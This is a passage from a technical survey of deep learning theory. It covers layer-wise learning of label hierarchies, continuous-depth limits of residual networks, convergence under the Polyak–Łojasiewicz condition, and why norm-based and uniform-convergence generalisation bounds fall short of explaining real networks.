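Better-behaved hierarchies need far fewer. If all inputs are $\pm1$ and every label depends on at most two others (or on two input coordinates at the first level), one can take $\xi=1/8$ and $B=3$, which gives about 4,600 layers per level. Ignoring constants and logarithms in the error bound, the two cases compare as follows:

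| | General bound | Each label depends on two others |
|---|---|---|
| Layers per level, for a million examples | 3.1 million | 4,600 |
| Error bound for one level and a million examples | $10^{60}$ | $3\times10^{32}$ |
| Examples needed to bring the bound below 1 | $3\times10^{67}$ | $10^{40}$ |

An error probability cannot exceed 1, so with a million examples the theorem guarantees nothing about new data in either case. The bound is so large because it comes from counting trained weights, of which there are about $Dn$ times the layer width. The depth enters the bound a second time through the network's sensitivity to changes in its weights. In the three-layer theorem, by contrast, the number of examples needed depends only logarithmically on the width. Daniely describes the bounds as polynomial but probably far from optimal.

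### What the result assumes about labels and training

The strongest assumption is that each training example comes with all its labels. Real data sets usually give only one of these labels, such as "dog", and leave out "animal" and any simpler labels. Daniely notes that other algorithms can learn hierarchies from such incomplete labels, but it is an open problem whether gradient-based training of a neural network can do so.

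Daniely argues that people unintentionally supply many intermediate labels, for instance in the text and pictures on the internet. A simplified model supports this idea by treating the brain as a circuit with $d$ neurons per level. Each additional label is a majority vote of $k$ randomly chosen neurons, some with their signs reversed. A vote of three matches each of its members three quarters of the time, on average over the random choices, so combining many votes recovers the neurons. The number of labels per level has to be well above $k^2d\log|\mathcal X|$, where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs. With $k=3$, $d=100$ and all $2^{100}$ binary inputs, this threshold is about 62,000. Nobody has yet tested whether the labels of real data form such hierarchies, which Daniely lists as future work.

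The result also requires the number of labels to equal the number of coordinates that pass from layer to layer, and the output matrix to be orthogonal. The non-standard loss function is infinite whenever a training prediction has the wrong sign or exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the prediction for an unlearned label has to stay at zero until a layer can predict that label without a mistake. Daniely expects joint training to work better than layer-by-layer training in practice, partly because higher layers could use a feature as soon as it is good enough, without waiting for the lower layers to finish.

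### When layers can learn one at a time

Layer-by-layer training can also succeed without intermediate labels. In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) study data generated from the label as a tree. At each of $L$ levels, every symbol is replaced by $s$ new ones according to one of $p$ rules, chosen at random, and the $s^L$ symbols at the bottom form the input. Ren and colleagues prove that a convolutional network with $L$ layers learns to recover the label from about $p^L$ examples, up to smaller factors, while shallow networks are conjectured to need $p^{s^L}$. For $p=4$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, these numbers are 64 and 65,536. Each layer learns to predict the label from one small group of symbols, by linear regression on random features. Groups that stand for the same higher-level symbol imply the same label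 probabilities, so the layer gives them similar outputs, and the next layer can treat them as one symbol. The proof assumes that groups with different meanings imply sufficiently different probabilities. The network has no skip connections. While a layer trains, the algorithm ignores the untrained layers above it, and Ren and colleagues remark only that one can imagine a residual link from the layer to the output.

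Backward correction is unnecessary here. A group of symbols affects the label only through the higher-level symbol it stands for, so the lower layer has no higher-level signal to overfit to. Ren and colleagues point out that the targets of Allen-Zhu and Li lack this property. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* also relies on layer-by-layer training in its proof and leaves open the problem of training all layers at once.

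Joint training may also find features that a lower layer would miss completely on its own. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, study a simplified form of layer-by-layer training in which each layer looks for directions whose values, or products of two values, correlate with the label. A small example shows how this can fail. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent standard normal inputs and let the label be

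$$y=x_1^3+(x_1^2-1)\,x_2 .$$

The label correlates with $x_1$, but its correlations with $x_2$, $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$ are all zero, so a lower layer of this kind finds only $x_1$. Now suppose that the upper layers have learned $x_1^3$. The sensitivity of their output to $x_1$ is $3x_1^2$. If the lower layer weights each label by this sensitivity, as backpropagation does, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,3x_1^2\,y\,x_2\,]=3\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^4-x_1^2]=6,$$

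and $x_2$ becomes visible.

Dandi and colleagues prove such a separation for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, their method with feedback from the upper layers was more accurate than the purely forward method at the same width. The method computes the leading directions from correlation matrices instead of running SGD. A theorem links it to real training, but only for the first phase after a very small random start, with the surrounding layers held fixed. The networks have no skip connections, so the benefit of this feedback does not depend on a residual architecture.

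## Very deep residual networks and their continuous-depth limit

When a residual network has many layers and each one changes its input only slightly, the network behaves much like the solution of a differential equation. The reference in a proof can then be an idealised, infinitely deep network that trains alongside the real one, instead of a fixed set of good weights. This comparison works even when training moves the weights far from their random start, but it does not by itself show that either network reaches a low error.

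### Layers as small steps

The differential equation $dh/ds=-h$ specifies how fast a number $h$ changes at each moment $s$. Euler's method solves it approximately by taking $L$ small steps:

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1L\left(-h^{\ell-1}\right),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L.$$

This has the form of a residual network with $L$ layers. The skip connection keeps the old value, the branch adds a small correction, and depth corresponds to time. Starting from $h=1$, the exact solution at $s=1$ is $e^{-1}\approx0.368$. Ten layers give $0.9^{10}\approx0.349$, and 100 layers give 0.366. Using ten times as many layers therefore reduces the error about tenfold, from 0.019 to 0.0018.

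In a real network, the layers start with different random weights. Suppose layer $\ell$ adds $\tfrac1L w_\ell h^{\ell-1}$, where the weights $w_\ell$ are independent with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1. Neighbouring weights can differ a lot, but the output depends mainly on the average weight across all layers. With 100 layers, the output typically differs from 0.366 by about 0.04. If each layer averages 100 such weights, the typical difference falls to about 0.004.

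### A limit that does not depend on width

Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, applies this idea to whole training runs. The network has $L$ layers with $m$ neurons each:

$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\frac{\alpha}{Lm}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi\big(h^{\ell-1},z^{j,\ell}\big).$$

The vector $h^\ell$ has $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is the embedding dimension. The function $\phi$ gives the contribution of one neuron with weights $z$. In a standard block, $z$ consists of input weights $u$ and output weights $v$, and $\phi=v\,\rho(\langle u,h\rangle/D)$ for a smooth activation $\rho$. At initialization, the neurons' weights $z$ are independent draws from the same distribution. For now, we take $\alpha=1$.

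As $L$ grows, the network approaches what Chizat calls a Neural Mean ODE (ODE stands for ordinary differential equation):

$$\frac{dh}{ds}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(h(s),Z(s))\big],\qquad 0\le s\le1,$$

where $Z(s)$ holds the weights of a random neuron at depth $s$. This limit has its own gradient descent. For training example $i$, let $b_i(s)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_i(s)$, which solves a similar equation backwards from the output. With $n$ examples and step size $\eta$, one training step is

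$$Z_{k+1}(s)=Z_k(s)-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \partial_z\phi\big(h_i(s),Z_k(s)\big)^\top b_i(s).$$

In the limit, $h_i$ and $b_i$ are averages over infinitely many neurons, so they are not random. Each neuron's path depends only on these averages and its own random start, so neurons that start independently stay independent. But in a finite network, every neuron slightly affects all the others.

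The width $m$ does not appear in the limit. Even a network with one neuron per layer approaches it as the depth grows. For a fixed embedding dimension and a fixed number of training steps, Chizat proves that the distance from the limit is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\varepsilon=\frac1L+\frac1{\sqrt{Lm}} .$$

This holds for the weights of every neuron and for the vectors $h$ and $b$ at every layer. The proof requires $\phi$ to be smooth, which rules out ReLU.

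### Coupling two training runs

The proof pairs each neuron with a twin in the infinite network. The twin starts with the same weights but follows the limit's training equation. Let $\Delta_k$ be the largest distance between a neuron and its twin after $k$ steps, so $\Delta_0=0$. At each step, three errors separate the vectors $h$ in the two networks:

- **Step length.** Each layer is an Euler step with an error of order $1/L^2$. Over $L$ layers, these add up to $1/L$.
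- **Sampling.** A layer averages only $m$ neurons, which causes an error of order $1/(L\sqrt m)$. The twins are independent, so the errors of different layers partly cancel, and their sum is only of order $\sqrt L\cdot\frac1{L\sqrt m}=\frac1{\sqrt{Lm}}$.
- **Training so far.** The neurons already differ from their twins, which adds an error of order $\Delta_k$.

An error in one layer also affects the layers above it. But each layer changes its input by only about $1/L$, so this multiplies the total by no more than a constant. The same reasoning covers $b$, and together the bounds give

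$$\Delta_{k+1}\le\Delta_k+\eta C(\Delta_k+\varepsilon),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_k\le\big(e^{C\eta k}-1\big)\,\varepsilon$$

for some constant $C$.

The cancellation between layers greatly reduces the sampling error. With $L = 100$ layers of $m = 100$ neurons, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{Lm} = 0.01$. An earlier bound that Chizat cites scales as $1/\sqrt m$, which gives 0.1.

The twins move during training, unlike the fixed random start in the proof of Du and colleagues, so the weights can move far from their initial values and still stay close to their twins. However, the exponential factor grows quickly with training. If $C=1$, it is 1.7 for $\eta k=1$ but about 22,000 for $\eta k=10$. The theorem therefore applies to a fixed amount of training, and longer training may require a much deeper network.

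### Which scalings let features change

At $\alpha=1$, the weights move by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows, and each neuron can learn a new feature. A larger $\alpha$ amplifies the neurons' contributions. Chizat divides the step size by $\alpha^2$ to keep training stable, so the weights move only by order $1/\alpha$, as in lazy training.

For large $\alpha$, each neuron behaves like its linear approximation at its initial weights. Chizat calls this the lazy ODE regime. It differs from the neural tangent kernel regime, because the network's output is still a nonlinear function of the weights: the layers feed into one another. If the random contributions average to zero at the start, the distance from the linearised limit is at most of order

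$$\frac1\alpha+\frac1L+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Lm}} .$$

With $Lm=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=10$, the first and last terms are both 0.1. Once $\alpha$ reaches $\sqrt{Lm}$, the initial randomness no longer averages out, and Chizat expects the limit to be a stochastic differential equation, which contains random noise at every depth. At fixed width, this value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a branch of order $1/\sqrt L$, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for a stable signal.

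Dividing the residual branch by the depth does not guarantee that features change. Du and colleagues also divide by the depth, but their output layer is so sensitive to the hidden vectors that tiny changes in them are enough to fit the data.

The embedding dimension also matters. In a standard block, the behaviour depends on the standard deviation $\sigma_v$ of the initial output weights $v$:

| Size of $\sigma_v$ | Effect of training |
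|---|---|
| Much larger than $\sqrt D$ | Each layer's own feature changes shrink like $\sqrt D/\sigma_v$ |
| About $\sqrt D$ | Features change substantially, and neurons can develop differently even if they start with the same $u$ |
| Much smaller than $\sqrt D$ | Features change substantially, but neurons that start with the same $u$ stay nearly identical |

For example, let $D=100$ and $\sigma_v=100$, so that $\sigma_v$ is ten times $\sqrt D$. The gradient for $u$ is then ten times larger than at $\sigma_v=10$, and the effect of a gradient step on the loss is 100 times larger. Stable training therefore requires a step size 100 times smaller, so $u$ moves a tenth as far.

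Chizat proves an error bound of order $1/L+\sqrt{D/(Lm)}$ when $\sigma_v$ is at most of order $\sqrt D$. This version requires clipped gradients and a width at least proportional to $D$. If $D$ and $m$ are about equal, as is common in practice, the bound is of order $1/\sqrt L$.

### A numerical check of the rate

Chizat tested the bound on ten random input–output pairs with $D=10$ and a tanh activation. A network with 1,000 layers of 1,000 neurons stood in for the limit. After 100 training steps, the errors of smaller networks closely followed

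$$\frac{0.15}{L}+\frac{0.22}{\sqrt{Lm}} .$$

At 100 layers, this formula gives an error of about 0.024 with one neuron per layer and 0.004 with 100 neurons per layer. Chizat fitted the two coefficients by hand, so the test supports the formula's dependence on depth and width but not the constants in the theorem.

Another experiment used 2,100 networks with up to 200 layers, 200 neurons per layer and 100 embedding dimensions. The errors matched the predicted dependence on $D$ as long as $D$ was not large compared with $Lm$. These problems were very small, but they included cases the theorem does not cover, such as networks with $m$ much smaller than $D$.

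### Letting the embedding dimension grow

Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let the embedding dimension go to infinity along with the depth and width. This adds a term of order $1/\sqrt D$ to the error:

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{D}{Lm}}+\frac1{\sqrt D}.$$

A network with $P$ weights has $LmD$ of order $P$. The bound is smallest when $D$ is of order $P^{1/3}$ and $Lm$ is of order $P^{2/3}$, and it is then of order $P^{-1/6}$. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a million times as many weights. In experiments, the error in the hidden vectors fell at the predicted rate, while the error in the output fell faster.

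The same researchers, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), then proved in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* that the limit is gradient descent on a Mean ODE with Gaussian initial weights. This description is much simpler than earlier ones, which involved the whole history of training. The distribution of the random weights is the same in every direction, so the hidden vector stays in the space spanned by the input and output embeddings. With ten input coordinates and one output, an infinitely large network reduces to a Mean ODE in 11 dimensions.

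The new theorem also removes the requirement that the width grow with $D$, so one neuron per layer is enough. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the complete argument for this step from a single prompt. The error bound does not depend on the number of examples and covers training on the whole data distribution. The theorem still fixes the number of training steps, and the constants may grow exponentially or faster with that number.

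*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) shows that, in residual networks without a nonlinear activation, width and depth can go to infinity in either order with the same result. The error from finite depth $L$ stays of order $1/\sqrt L$ over any fixed number of training steps.

### Networks whose layers start out identical

A network can also approach a differential equation because its weights vary smoothly from layer to layer. Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs*, ask whether training preserves this smoothness. Their layers have the form

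$$h^{\ell}=h^{\ell-1}+\frac1{L\sqrt m}\,V^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac1{\sqrt q}\,W^{\ell}h^{\ell-1}\right),$$

where $q$ is the embedding dimension. Every $V^\ell$ starts at zero, and all layers start with the same random matrix $W$.

Neighbouring layers receive almost the same input and almost the same backward signal, with differences of order $1/L$. Their gradients are therefore similar too. If $r(t)$ is the distance between the weights of two neighbouring layers at training time $t$, then

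$$r'(t)\le a\,r(t)+\frac{c}{L},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(t)\le\frac{c\,t\,e^{at}}{L}$$

for constants $a$ and $c$. The weights thus remain a smooth function of depth for any finite training time. As $L$ grows, they converge to a limiting function, and the network converges to the corresponding neural ODE. Marion and colleagues prove this for a smooth activation and gradient flow with clipped gradients. In their experiments on synthetic data, the distance between neighbouring layers shrank like $1/L$, and it grew much more slowly with training time than the exponential bound allows.

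They also trained convolutional versions on CIFAR-10 and judged by eye whether the trained weights varied smoothly with depth. The GELU activation function in the table is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | Same in all layers | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Same in all layers | 88.1% | No |
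| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

The networks with smooth weights were less accurate. Marion and colleagues conclude that the other networks do not approximate a neural ODE. That conclusion is too strong if "neural ODE" includes Mean ODEs, because Chizat's networks have independent, irregular weights and still approach a differential equation through their averages. The CIFAR-10 experiment does not test for that kind of limit.

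### When the limit learns

A deep residual network can be close to its continuous-depth limit and still have high error. With standard blocks and independent, zero-mean initial weights, the limit passes its input through unchanged at initialization. A deep network does nearly the same, so the two agree closely before any training. Showing that training lowers the limit's error requires a separate argument.

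Such arguments often use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires the loss $\mathcal L$ to satisfy

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge\mu\,\mathcal L$$

for some $\mu>0$, so the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate $\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2$, and therefore $\mathcal L(t)\le e^{-\mu t}\mathcal L(0)$. The condition only has to hold within some distance $R$ of the initial weights, provided that training stays there. The total distance travelled is at most $2\sqrt{\mathcal L(0)/\mu}$, so it is enough that

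$$\mathcal L(0)<\frac{\mu R^2}{4}.$$

With $\mu=0.1$ and $R=2$, the initial loss has to be below 0.1.

Barboni, Peyré and Vialard (2024), in *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets*, establish this condition for infinitely deep networks. For $n$ examples and a loss such as the squared error, they show that

$$\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\ge\frac{2e^{-C'}}{n}\left(\int_0^1\lambda_{\min}(s)\,ds\right)\mathcal L .$$

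Here $\lambda_{\min}(s)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix for the neurons at depth $s$, much like the eigenvalue in the proof of Du and colleagues, and $C'$ depends on the size of the weights. Gradient flow then reaches a global minimum if there are enough sufficiently varied neurons and the initial loss is low. The number of neurons per layer can be finite. *Global convergence of ResNets* (2021), an earlier paper by the same researchers, required each block to be linear in its trained weights, which for standard blocks means training only the output weights.

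The low initial loss is a serious restriction, because the network must already be fairly accurate when training starts. Marion and colleagues have a similar restriction, because their network initially outputs zero and they require the training labels to be small. Their other main conditions, up to constants, are a width of at least $n$ and a depth of at least $\sqrt{nq}$. The loss then goes to zero, and the weights converge to a smooth function of depth even as the training time goes to infinity.

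A width proportional to $n$ is a large improvement on the $n^4$ required by Du and colleagues. But for a million examples and $q=1000$, the theorem also requires about 32,000 layers, and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is guaranteed only while each matrix stays within about 0.00003 of its initial value. The initial matrix $W$ has a Frobenius norm of about 32,000, so this convergence result covers only training in which $W$ barely changes.

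In principle, one could combine a convergence proof for the limit with Chizat's coupling argument by choosing a network deep enough to stay close to the limit until the limit's loss is low. However, the two results make different assumptions, and the exponential factor in the coupling bound makes this impractical. If $\mu=0.1$, the guaranteed time for a 100-fold reduction in the loss is about 46. With $C=1$ in the coupling bound, the factor is $e^{46}\approx10^{20}$, so the network would need more than $10^{20}$ layers. In Chizat's small experiment, the finite networks were still close to the limit after 100 steps, when the loss was close to zero, so the exponential factor is probably far too pessimistic, at least for such simple problems.

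## What the theorems share and what they say about generalisation

The theorems compare the trained network with very different things, and only some of them support conclusions about new data. In this table, $N$ is the number of training examples, $H$ the number of layers and $\varepsilon$ the target error. The sizes omit constants, logarithms and most properties of the data.

| Theorem | Reference object | What stays close, and in which norm | Training | Size needed | Condition on the target | What it bounds |
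|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The network at its random start | Weights to the start, Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt m$ | Gradient descent, all layers | Width $N^4H^2$ | None except bounded labels | Training error |
| E and colleagues | A random feature model | Outputs, for every input of length 1 | Gradient flow, stopped early | Depth of at least $N^3$ | An average of random neurons with bounded coefficients | Population risk |
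| Frei and colleagues | The linear approximation at the start | Weights to the start, Frobenius norm | Gradient descent | Width $\varepsilon^{-14}$ | A margin between the classes | Population risk |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, three layers | Reference weights $W^*$, $V^*$ | Weights to the start, Frobenius and spectral norms | SGD on fresh examples | Polynomial width | $F+\alpha G(F)$ with small $\alpha$ | Population risk, down to order $\alpha^4$ |
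| Sun and colleagues | Reference weights and a sparse graph matrix | Weights as above, graph matrices by largest column sum | SGD on random labelled nodes | Polynomial width | The same form, on a graph | Average error over all nodes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, many layers | The target's own features | Trained features to the target's, up to a rotation | Staged SGD with noise and penalties | Polynomial width | Layered polynomials of decreasing weight | Population risk, arbitrarily small |
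| Daniely | A vector $w^*$ for each label and layer | Nothing, but $w^*$ has Euclidean length at most 1 | One convex problem per layer | Polynomial width and depth | A hierarchy, with every label given | Population risk |
| Chizat | An infinitely deep network that trains alongside | Each neuron to its twin, largest distance | Gradient descent, fixed number of steps | Large depth, any width | None | Neither |

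Most of these proofs find a region around the random initial weights in which a simple formula describes how changing the weights affects the network. They then show that training stays in this region and reduces the error. The exceptions are Daniely's proof, where the random neurons stay fixed, and Chizat's, where the reference moves along with the network.

Every theorem in the table that bounds the error on new data must include a condition on the target, because no method can predict new labels that have no pattern. In several of the theorems, this condition involves the size of the reference. For instance, a more complicated base signal needs a larger $W^*$, and the number of examples required in the three-layer theorem grows with the square of the limit on its size.

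### What a bound on population risk covers

The three-layer theorem holds for every distribution of inputs of length 1. For each such distribution, it guarantees that a network trained on examples from it does well on new examples from the same distribution, but not on examples from a different one.

Population risk is also an average. A risk of 0.01 can come from an error of 1 on a group of inputs that makes up 1% of the data and an error of 0 everywhere else. If the network later receives only inputs from that group, its average error is 1. The bound still helps when the input distribution shifts mildly. If no kind of input becomes more than twice as common as before, the average error at most doubles. There is no bound on the error for inputs that never occur under the training distribution.

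The guarantee can also require more examples than are available. If $C^*=10^4$ is taken literally, the three-layer theorem requires about $4\times10^8/\delta^2$ examples even for a linear base signal with one output. For a risk of order $\delta=0.1$, that is about $4\times10^{10}$ examples, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

### Networks also fit random labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether networks of ordinary size can fit labels that have no pattern. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard networks on these labels, including a small version of Inception, a convolutional network with about 1.65 million weights.

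| Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Neither run used weight decay or altered copies of the images. Adding both raised the test accuracy with true labels to 89.05%, so these techniques account for only a small part of the difference between the two runs. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted about 95% of the random labels.

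Both networks have low training error, so low training error cannot explain why only one of them generalises. Du and colleagues set out to solve two puzzles, one of which is why networks can fit arbitrary labels, and their theorem offers an explanation for that. But the theorem applies equally to true and random labels, so it cannot account for the difference between 86% and 10%.

The experiment also affects bounds based on Rademacher complexity. If the set of functions contains every network that an architecture can represent, and for almost any random signs some network in the set matches them, the complexity is close to its maximum and the bound is useless. A useful bound has to be based on a smaller set, such as the networks whose weights have a norm below some limit.

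### How a norm limit bounds the gap

The calculation is simplest for linear predictors $\langle w,x\rangle$, with inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length at most $B$. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these predictors satisfy

$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\frac{2B}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

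The middle term is twice the bound on the Rademacher complexity. Given random signs $\xi_n$, the best $w$ points in the direction of $\sum_n\xi_nx_n$. The random signs make the terms of this sum partly cancel, so its length is at most about $\sqrt N$, not $N$. The average match over $N$ examples is then at most $B\sqrt N/N=B/\sqrt N$.

For $B=10$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the two added terms are 0.2 and 0.015. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. A network close to its random start is nearly linear in its increments, so the same calculation applies, with the network's derivatives in place of $x$ and the norm limit in place of $B$. Frei and colleagues need an extra term because the network is not exactly linear.

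A norm limit can also separate real labels from random ones. Suppose the network outputs zero at the start, and replace it by its linear approximation there. The smallest change to the weights that fits the labels $y$ exactly has squared length

$$y^\top G^{-1}y ,$$

where $G$ is the Gram matrix. Take the earlier example of two similar inputs, where $G$ has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1. Giving both inputs the label 1 requires a squared length of $2/1.9\approx1.05$. Giving them the labels $1$ and $-1$ requires $2/0.1=20$. Labels that agree with the network's notion of similarity are cheap to fit, and labels that contradict it are expensive.

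For random labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the average squared length is the sum of $1/\lambda_i$ over all $N$ eigenvalues of $G$. If the diagonal entries of $G$ are 1, this sum is at least $N$. So $B$ must be at least about $\sqrt N$, and the term $2B/\sqrt N$ is at least about 2, which makes the bound useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. If the label vector lies along eigenvectors of $G$ with large eigenvalues, $B$ can stay bounded as $N$ grows, and the gap shrinks.

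The distance limit of Du and colleagues does not reflect this distinction, because it must hold for the worst possible labels. It is proportional to $\sqrt N\,\|y-u(0)\|/\lambda_0$, and the error vector $y-u(0)$ typically has length of order $\sqrt N$, so the limit grows like $N$ even when $\lambda_0$ is fixed. Substituting it for $B$ therefore gives a bound on the gap that grows with the amount of data.

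### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

The bound above is a uniform convergence bound, meaning that it holds for all predictors in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that this approach can fail however carefully one chooses the set. In their MNIST experiments, as the training set grew, the weights moved further from their initial values and several norm-based bounds increased, although the test error fell.

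They also proved that the approach fails for some simple learning problems. The following is a simplified version of their linear example. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to the label times 0.01, and ten million noise coordinates that together form a random vector of length 1. Starting from zero, one gradient step on 1,000 examples gives weights proportional to $\sum_n y_nx_n$. Multiply the prediction by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer:

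- On a new example, the signal contributes $1000\cdot0.01^2=0.1$ and the noise adds a random amount of about 0.01. The classifier is almost always right.
- On a training example, the example's own noise vector adds a further 1, which gives about 1.1.
- On a training example with its noise vector reversed, the result is about $0.1-1=-0.9$, which is wrong.

Reversing all the noise vectors produces a data set that was just as likely as the original. The classifier misclassifies every example in it, although its population error is close to zero. Any set of predictors that includes the algorithm's typical outputs therefore contains one with a gap of nearly 1 on a typical data set. A uniform bound on the gap must also be nearly 1.

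This gap is in the harmless direction, because the error on the data set is higher than the population error and a user only needs a bound on how far the population error can exceed the training error. But in the example, the obvious way to prove such a one-sided bound is to show that all typical outputs have low population error, which is what the bound was supposed to establish.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, give a better answer. They find the same failure in linear regression with many useless features. But when they consider only predictors of limited norm that fit the training data exactly, a uniform bound does explain why learning works. In the example above, this kind of restriction excludes the pairing of the classifier with the reversed data set, because the classifier does not fit that data.

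*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) compares the trained predictor with a simpler surrogate, applies uniform convergence to the surrogate, and separately bounds the difference between the two. For the linear example, a natural surrogate is the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. E and colleagues similarly compare a deep network with a random feature model.

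The objection does not invalidate any theorem in the table. Frei and colleagues use uniform convergence, and their bound goes to zero under their assumptions. Allen-Zhu and Li do not need uniform convergence for the three-layer theorem, because SGD draws a fresh example at every step. The objection matters more for attempts to extend these results to ordinary training. The distances that Nagarajan and Kolter measured grew with the number of examples, whereas the norm limits in the three-layer theorem do not depend on that number.

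### How far real networks move

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel of a 20-layer residual network during ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their kernel distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, treated as vectors, so it is zero if the kernel is only rescaled. The kernel changed rapidly during the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then at a slower, steady rate. The ReLU activation patterns changed in a similar way.

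To test whether this affects accuracy, they trained the full network for a while, replaced it with its linear approximation at the current weights, and trained that. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the test error of switching at random initialisation. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched a network trained normally for 200. This suggests that the network learns much of what the initial kernel lacks very early in training.

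Large step sizes are only part of the reason. Fort and colleagues also cut the full network's step size from 0.1 to 0.001 during training, and the network still beat the linear approximation if they made the cut in the first few epochs, but not later. A proof that linearises at the random initialisation therefore misses the most important phase of training. A proof that linearises a few epochs later might describe the rest of training fairly well, but it could no longer treat the weights as random and independent of the data.

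Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested how wide a network must be to meet a condition under which natural gradient descent, which rescales each step using the network's derivatives, provably converges fast. The condition requires these derivatives to stay nearly constant within a certain distance of the starting weights. A two-layer ReLU network with only 16 training examples violated it even with ten million neurons. The change in the derivatives shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$, the same power as the flip term in the three-layer proof. A 10-layer wide residual network with 400 CIFAR-10 images violated the condition by many orders of magnitude, and more data made the violation worse.

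This does not contradict the theorem behind the condition. The theorem requires a width of order $N^4/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $N=16$ and $\delta=0.1$, the factor $N^4/\delta^3$ is about 66 million, and a small eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ raises the requirement further. The test also used random points at the given distance from the start, and training may pass through better-behaved ones.

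The weights provide more direct evidence. Wenger and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks and measured the total movement relative to the initial weights. This movement approached zero as a two-layer network grew wider, but it remained large in wide residual networks trained to high accuracy, even at widths beyond those used in practice.

Real residual networks can still be lazy. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) reports wide residual networks whose loss curves on a small part of CIFAR-10 closely resembled those of their linear approximations. The curves separated when random noise was added to the labels during training. So whether a network is lazy depends on the data and the training method as well as the width.

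A kernel can change a lot in training even when it hardly depends on the random draw of the initial weights. In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained plain convolutional networks to distinguish airplanes from frogs, with up to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer. The kernel generally turned further during training when the network was deeper relative to its width, even with small initial weights, for which different random draws gave nearly the same kernel. These measurements show why Du and colleagues had to prove separately that the Gram matrix stays near its starting value.

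The results may not carry over to residual networks. As Matveev and colleagues note, suitably scaled residual networks have the same limit whether depth or width goes to infinity first, so the ratio of depth to width may matter less. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) found that practical ResNets show the opposite trend with width to the one kernel theory predicts. They attribute this to the combination of skip connections and batch normalisation, a combination that none of the theorems in the table covers.

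Small weight changes in each layer do not guarantee a fixed kernel either. *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) describes very deep networks in which each layer's movement vanishes as depth grows, but the combined effect does not. For example, if a network has 10,000 layers with a branch factor of 0.01, and training moves each layer's weights by about 0.01, each layer changes the signal by about 0.0001. If these changes point the same way, they add up to about 1. The features can therefore change during training, so measurements of weight movement alone cannot show that a deep network behaves like a kernel method.

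There is also some evidence against the view that smaller weights generalise better. Goldblum and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different penalties. A penalty that pulled the weights towards zero gave a test accuracy of 94.06%, while one that pulled their total norm towards a larger value gave 94.86%. Batch normalisation makes the scale of many weights nearly irrelevant, but the larger norm also did better in a 20-layer residual network without it. These experiments don't test the theorems directly, because the theorems limit how far the weights move from their random starting values, not their total norm.

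### Why a loose bound can still be informative

The required widths are sufficient conditions, so a narrower network may still train well. A width requirement that is larger than necessary also does not make the rest of a theorem wrong. For example, the limit on the residual branch that Zhang and colleagues derived also held in their experiments with far narrower networks.

Goldblum and colleagues criticise much of deep learning theory, but they consider the approach of Du and colleagues promising, even though it requires unrealistically wide networks. When they started a plain deep network from weights that copy a linear classifier, training left the loss at 1.57, compared with 0.006 from the usual random start. Bad minima therefore exist, and a theory of why training succeeds has to account for the starting point, as these proofs do.

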